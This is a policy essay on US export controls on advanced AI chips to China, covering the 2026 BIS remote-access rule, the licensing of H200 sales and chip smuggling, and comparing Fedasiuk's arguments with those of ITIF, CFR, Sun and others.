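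The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, dealt with that. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Suppose a data centre in Japan orders several thousand H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence. BIS would consider the application case by case. If the Shanghai company rented only 700 chips, or about 11 million TPP, the rule would not require a licence.

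*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers harder cases. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. If the Japanese operator starts with local customers and later rents more than the limit to the Shanghai company, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

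The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. In response to the rule, Nvidia quickly asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite.

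Several routes remain open. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to everything a Chinese company rents around the world. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, but the same chips can do other work, so an operator would have to know what its customer is running. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

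The "knowledge" test brings back the problem of identifying the buyer. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs, but a well-disguised customer could still get through. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies "contestable".

The limit is far above the PLA's smaller needs. The sixteen H100s that the military laboratory wanted total about 253,000 TPP, or 2 per cent of the limit. Other rules on military users might apply to such a customer, but the November limit is meant for companies that train or run large models.

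### The H200 and the return to judging buyers

On January 15, 2026, BIS loosened the controls on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, which has about three times the A100's computing power, is well below both limits.

An exporter must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers and that making more for China will not use factory capacity that Americans need. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must name any remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen its customers to exclude prohibited ones.

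The laboratory can confirm what a chip does, but BIS relies on the application and the Chinese buyer's own checks to establish who will use it. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu doubted that officials could reliably tell which buyers would pass chips or finished systems to the PLA. This policy depends on officials being able to do so for a much more powerful chip than any in the 2022 study.

One condition does address finished systems. Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters must verify that users will not pass on models trained with the chips to anyone not disclosed to BIS. On its face, this would stop a Chinese company from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download. It would be hard to enforce, because a company with several kinds of chip could say it trained the model on others.

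Few H200s have reached China. Nvidia shipped the first ones in the summer, and by late August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026). The US government had approved up to 100,000 per company. Nvidia said the sales made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion that quarter.

China's government was also holding sales back. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it issued import licences case by case and required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. But the January rule offers easier review only for chips going to China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in another country still face a presumption of denial, so much of the allowance may be unusable.

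On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company no longer intended to sell H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. Huang returned as chief executive six days after Kress's statement and could reverse the decision.

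So far the lost sales have not done the "severe and potentially catastrophic" damage described in the 2022 study as a risk of a sudden embargo. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 25, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. But its Chinese business shrank over several years, while worldwide demand for AI chips grew enormously. A complete ban in 2022, when Nvidia was much smaller and ChatGPT had not yet come out, could have done much more harm.

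## 2025 and 2026: Fedasiuk's later arguments beside those of other analysts

Since leaving government, Fedasiuk has argued that the United States should sell its AI chips widely abroad, but not to China. The summary of his *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (2026), an AEI post from October 7, calls America the world's supplier of advanced computing power and recommends exporting it, "just not to China". He had explained much of his thinking in August, in a long interview with Faster, Please!, the newsletter and podcast of his AEI colleague James Pethokoukis.

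### Selling to everyone else

Fedasiuk told Pethokoukis that AI models are becoming cheaper to run, but that using them on a large scale still takes enormous numbers of chips. He is most concerned about whose chips other countries install. A country that buys American chips, he argued, will probably train its programmers to use them, and those programmers will tend to build on American software. He also argued that Chinese hardware would bring security risks, citing Huawei's 5G equipment, which he said gave China's defence and intelligence services "enormous collection opportunities" in the countries that bought it.

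Fedasiuk expects China to subsidise chip production, undercut its rivals and raise prices once they have gone, as he says it did with electric cars, solar cells and steel. He wants American chips in the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Japan and a few other developed economies before China can supply them, which he thinks could happen by 2028 or 2029. Because chips are scarce, some American customers would have to wait, and he suggested that Singapore might need to come before "certain constituencies in Des Moines".

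How urgent this is depends on when China will have chips to spare. Fedasiuk drew his figures from *Voltcraft*, a report he and others had just written for AEI. They estimate that the American system makes about 20 times as much computing power as China's, and that by 2028 it could make eight times as many chipsets. The research group Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei by their supplies of fast memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the chips themselves.

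| Source | American lead in | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk in Faster, Please! | Production | 20 times (2026) | 8 times (2028) |
| Epoch AI | Supply of fast memory | 73 times (2026) | 11 times (2028) |
| Epoch AI | Computing power per gigabyte of that memory | nearly 3 times (2026) | 9 times (2028) |
| CFR | Power of the best chips | 5 times (2025) | 17 times (2027) |

In these forecasts, China catches up in the number of chips it can make but falls further behind in the power of each chip. Multiplying Epoch AI's two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The eightfold lead Fedasiuk gives is much smaller, probably because it counts chipsets rather than their computing power. He said that the answer depends on the measure. The drop in his figures from 20 to 8 may also exaggerate China's progress, since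 the 20 was for computing power rather than chipsets.

Fedasiuk also estimated that China could meet about a third of its demand by 2028, so any chip it exported then would be one that a Chinese company wanted. Beijing might still subsidise some exports for political reasons, but large exports of cheap Chinese chips before 2030 look unlikely. Fedasiuk expected China to reach volume production of high-end chips within five or six years, and thought it might crowd out its competitors in the next 10 to 20 years.

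Huawei cannot get the machines that print the smallest circuits, so it plans to stack circuits vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. Fedasiuk's August 26 commentary, *Huawei Can't Shrink Its Chips, So It's Folding Them*, is evidently about this method. Epoch AI does not expect the first Huawei AI chip of this kind until 2030.

### How this compares with the embargo he opposed

In 2022 Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu had warned against an embargo on AI chips for China. Refusing advanced chips to every Chinese buyer resembles an embargo but covers fewer products, since the one they discussed would have included all AI chips, even the older and weaker ones in their study. "Advanced" suggests something closer to the chips that BIS has restricted since October 2022. A one-line summary is too short to show where Fedasiuk would draw the limit, or whether he would allow sales of a chip like the H20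 to China.

The market has also changed. The 2022 study warned that American chip designers would lose the revenue that pays for their research. In the August interview, Fedasiuk described "a seller's market" with extraordinary demand. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in Shanghai, it can probably sell it elsewhere, so losing the Chinese sale costs the company much less than in 2022. Fedasiuk did not mention the study's warning, but the strong demand answers most of it. The study also questioned whether Taiwan and South Korea would join an embargo. Washington has since claimed authority over advanced chips made there, so it depends less on those governments passing their own bans.

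Fedasiuk's view has probably hardened as well. The 2022 study left open whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all. His 2026 article with Torres is titled *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, although it deals partly with chipmaking machines rather than chips.

Fedasiuk's aim has also widened since the 2022 study, which was about keeping chips from the Chinese military. In 2026 he is mainly worried about China's computing industry as a whole and its influence abroad, so sales to civilian companies matter too, even if the PLA never benefits from them.

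### Whether to sell the H200

Fedasiuk did not discuss the H200 in the August interview, but it presumably counts as an advanced chip. Other analysts disagreed about President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the H200 sales. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that they would shift revenue from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which could spend it on developing better chips, and would keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF objected only to the government's 25 per cent fee, which it said would leave Nvidia with less to spend on research or force it to charge more.

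The argument about research money has become much weaker, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue has soared with almost no help from H200 sales to China.

ITIF's point about reliance is harder to dismiss, and Fedasiuk makes much the same point about Singapore. But China's government, unlike Singapore's, is determined to replace American chips. Fedasiuk's AEI colleague Derek Scissors (2026) argues in *US-China* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who expect China to stay dependent overlook both Xi Jinping's intention to make China less dependent on the world and his successes so far.

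*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, explains how China can accept American chips without becoming dependent on them. Chinese companies use the chips to keep up in AI now, while the state funds a domestic industry to replace them later. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, so temporarily loosening export controls would not persuade it to stop funding that industry.

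China's response to the H200 partly supports each side. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe a Chinese debate over whether to buy the chips to speed up AI development or do without them to build self-sufficiency. The government later restricted imports, which it would have had less reason to do if the H200 posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers. ITIF is therefore probably right that sales would take business from them. But Nvidia is unlikely to keep China dependent on its chips if the Chinese government is willing to refuse them.

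Other analysts opposed the sales because the chips would help China's AI companies. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues that the sales end the policy of keeping the largest possible lead. CFR also disputes the fear that Huawei was catching up, which was one of the reasons for the decision. If Huawei is falling further behind, the United States has less need to sell China better chips to hold on to the market. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power would probably decide the competition in AI, and gave export controls much of the credit for the widening gap between American and Chinese chips.

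Sales to China could also leave American customers with fewer chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worry Nvidia would make H200s with manufacturing capacity that could have produced equal or better chips for the United States. BIS requires exporters to certify that this will not happen, but while factories are short of capacity, a large Chinese order would probably displace other production.

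The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position, arguing that a limited number of H200s would matter far less than millions. On that view, the sales have mattered little so far. The H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by late August came to less than 3 per cent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of diverted chips. If that estimate is even roughly right, Washington could limit China's computing power more by stopping smugglers than by refusing licences for H200 sales at their current volume.

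### Resellers and rented chips

American prosecutors disrupted a $160 million smuggling network in December 2025 and announced a $2.5 billion smuggling prosecution the following March, according to Sun's Lawfare article *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026). Both amounts are far smaller than SemiAnalysis's estimate of diversion in 2026 alone. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), the scale of smuggling was still unknown after Huang testified to Congress in early December, and an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called on the government to close the gaps in the controls.

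Allowing some sales makes enforcement harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 decision as a willingness to trade "strict exclusion for managed access". If the United States licensed no H200s for China, any H200 found in a Shanghai data centre would be evidence of a violation. Once BIS has licensed thousands, an investigator has to work out whether that chip was one of them. This is a good practical argument for Fedasiuk's simpler rule.

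Fedasiuk would deal with resellers by deciding on chip sales country by country. He told Faster, Please! that sales to partners should depend on their security measures against chips being "surreptitiously sold to Chinese enterprises". He would also prefer large American cloud companies to build the data centres abroad and keep some control over how they operate. Such a company has far more to lose from breaking US law than a small distributor, and it keeps the chips in its own buildings. But his plan includes little about chips that Nvidia sells to anyone else.

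On remote access, he said only that computing power should not be "made available to China's security institutions". He did not say whether an ordinary Chinese company should be able to rent American chips abroad.

Singapore, his own example of a promising customer, shows why that matters. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company there, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule's licence requirement for Singapore exempts American companies, which is close to the arrangement Fedasiuk had favoured three months earlier.

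The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants to export American AI to partners, and it pays more attention to what they might fear. It recommends offering them data centres on their own territory and confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. A foreign ministry could then use an American system with less worry about who might see its files. The same protection could make the November rule's exemption for recommendation systems harder to enforce, because the operator could check who a customer is but would have to trust the customer's account of what it is running.

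### Allies as customers

In 2022 Fedasiuk wanted Taiwan and South Korea to help restrict sales to China, but he now writes about allies mostly as buyers and partners. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he urged Europe to combine its capabilities with American capital and warned that Chinese overcapacity could divide democracies "into competing digital spheres". Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *Choosing Victory*, includes a speech to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on the same subject.

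Fedasiuk doubts that Europe can build a complete alternative of its own, which he thinks would be extremely expensive. He expects countries without enough power or computing infrastructure to end up relying on either the United States or China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, is less confident about the American position. Its paper *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against fixating on today's strengths and argues that the United States cannot match China's scale without a coalition.

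One of Fedasiuk's ideas could strain such a coalition. Because Americans increasingly object to data centres near their homes, he wants some data centres abroad to reserve part of their capacity for American users. The host country would give up electricity and land for a service that its own people might not get, and its voters may object to data centres too. IFP would offer hosts a little more, including help in testing AI systems for themselves.

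A change in China's policy on AI models could make American exports more attractive. In August Fedasiuk said that Chinese models appealed to other countries because of their permissive licences. But in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) says that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If he is right, foreign governments would lose one of their main reasons for choosing Chinese models.

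### China's own incentives

Charles Sun criticises Fedasiuk on different grounds in a Lawfare article. He focuses mainly on AI models, particularly Fedasiuk's proposals to limit the spread of Chinese open-source models and Joe Khawam's proposal to punish distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Sun argues that these proposals rely on American restrictions and don't address the rewards that China's government offers its companies.

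The argument also applies to chips. When the United States restricts them, Chinese companies have to rely more on domestic chips, which the state subsidises. This gives the companies more reason to follow the state's priorities and to get better technology however they can, including by distillation. Washington responds with tighter controls, which make the companies rely even more on domestic chips.

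Sun cites the subsidies in Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, which refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 per cent if it does not. On a bill of 10 million yuan, a company would pay 6 million with domestic chips or 7 million with foreign ones. Foreign chips would have to do about 17 per cent more work for the same pre-refund price to be the better deal. An H200 could plausibly manage that, so a subsidy of this size probably matters most when companies cannot get H200s. That supports Sun's claim that controls push companies towards domestic chips.

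The controls can still serve their purpose of limiting China's computing power, since a company can be loyal to Beijing and still be short of chips. Sun accepts that American measures have raised Chinese costs and helped preserve part of the lead. He also says the cycle would break down if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models, though he thinks this has not happened yet. The widening gap in chip performance that CFR and Epoch AI forecast could bring that point closer.

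There is better evidence that controls have encouraged China to build its own industry. Sun quotes congressional testimony from April 2026 in which the analyst Kyle Chan said the controls had prompted "an accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to build a domestic supply chain. In 2022 Fedasiuk doubted that controls would make much difference to China's efforts to build its own industry. Perry World House argues more narrowly that strict controls would add little to the effort now. Chan and Perry World House could both be right if most of the controls' effect came from the early ones.

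Sun's argument does not support selling the H200 either, since sales would give Chinese companies better hardware and leave the subsidies in place. He suggests that the United States try to attract and keep more of the world's best AI researchers. By his figures, nearly half of those researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Washington could follow this suggestion and still refuse to sell China advanced chips.
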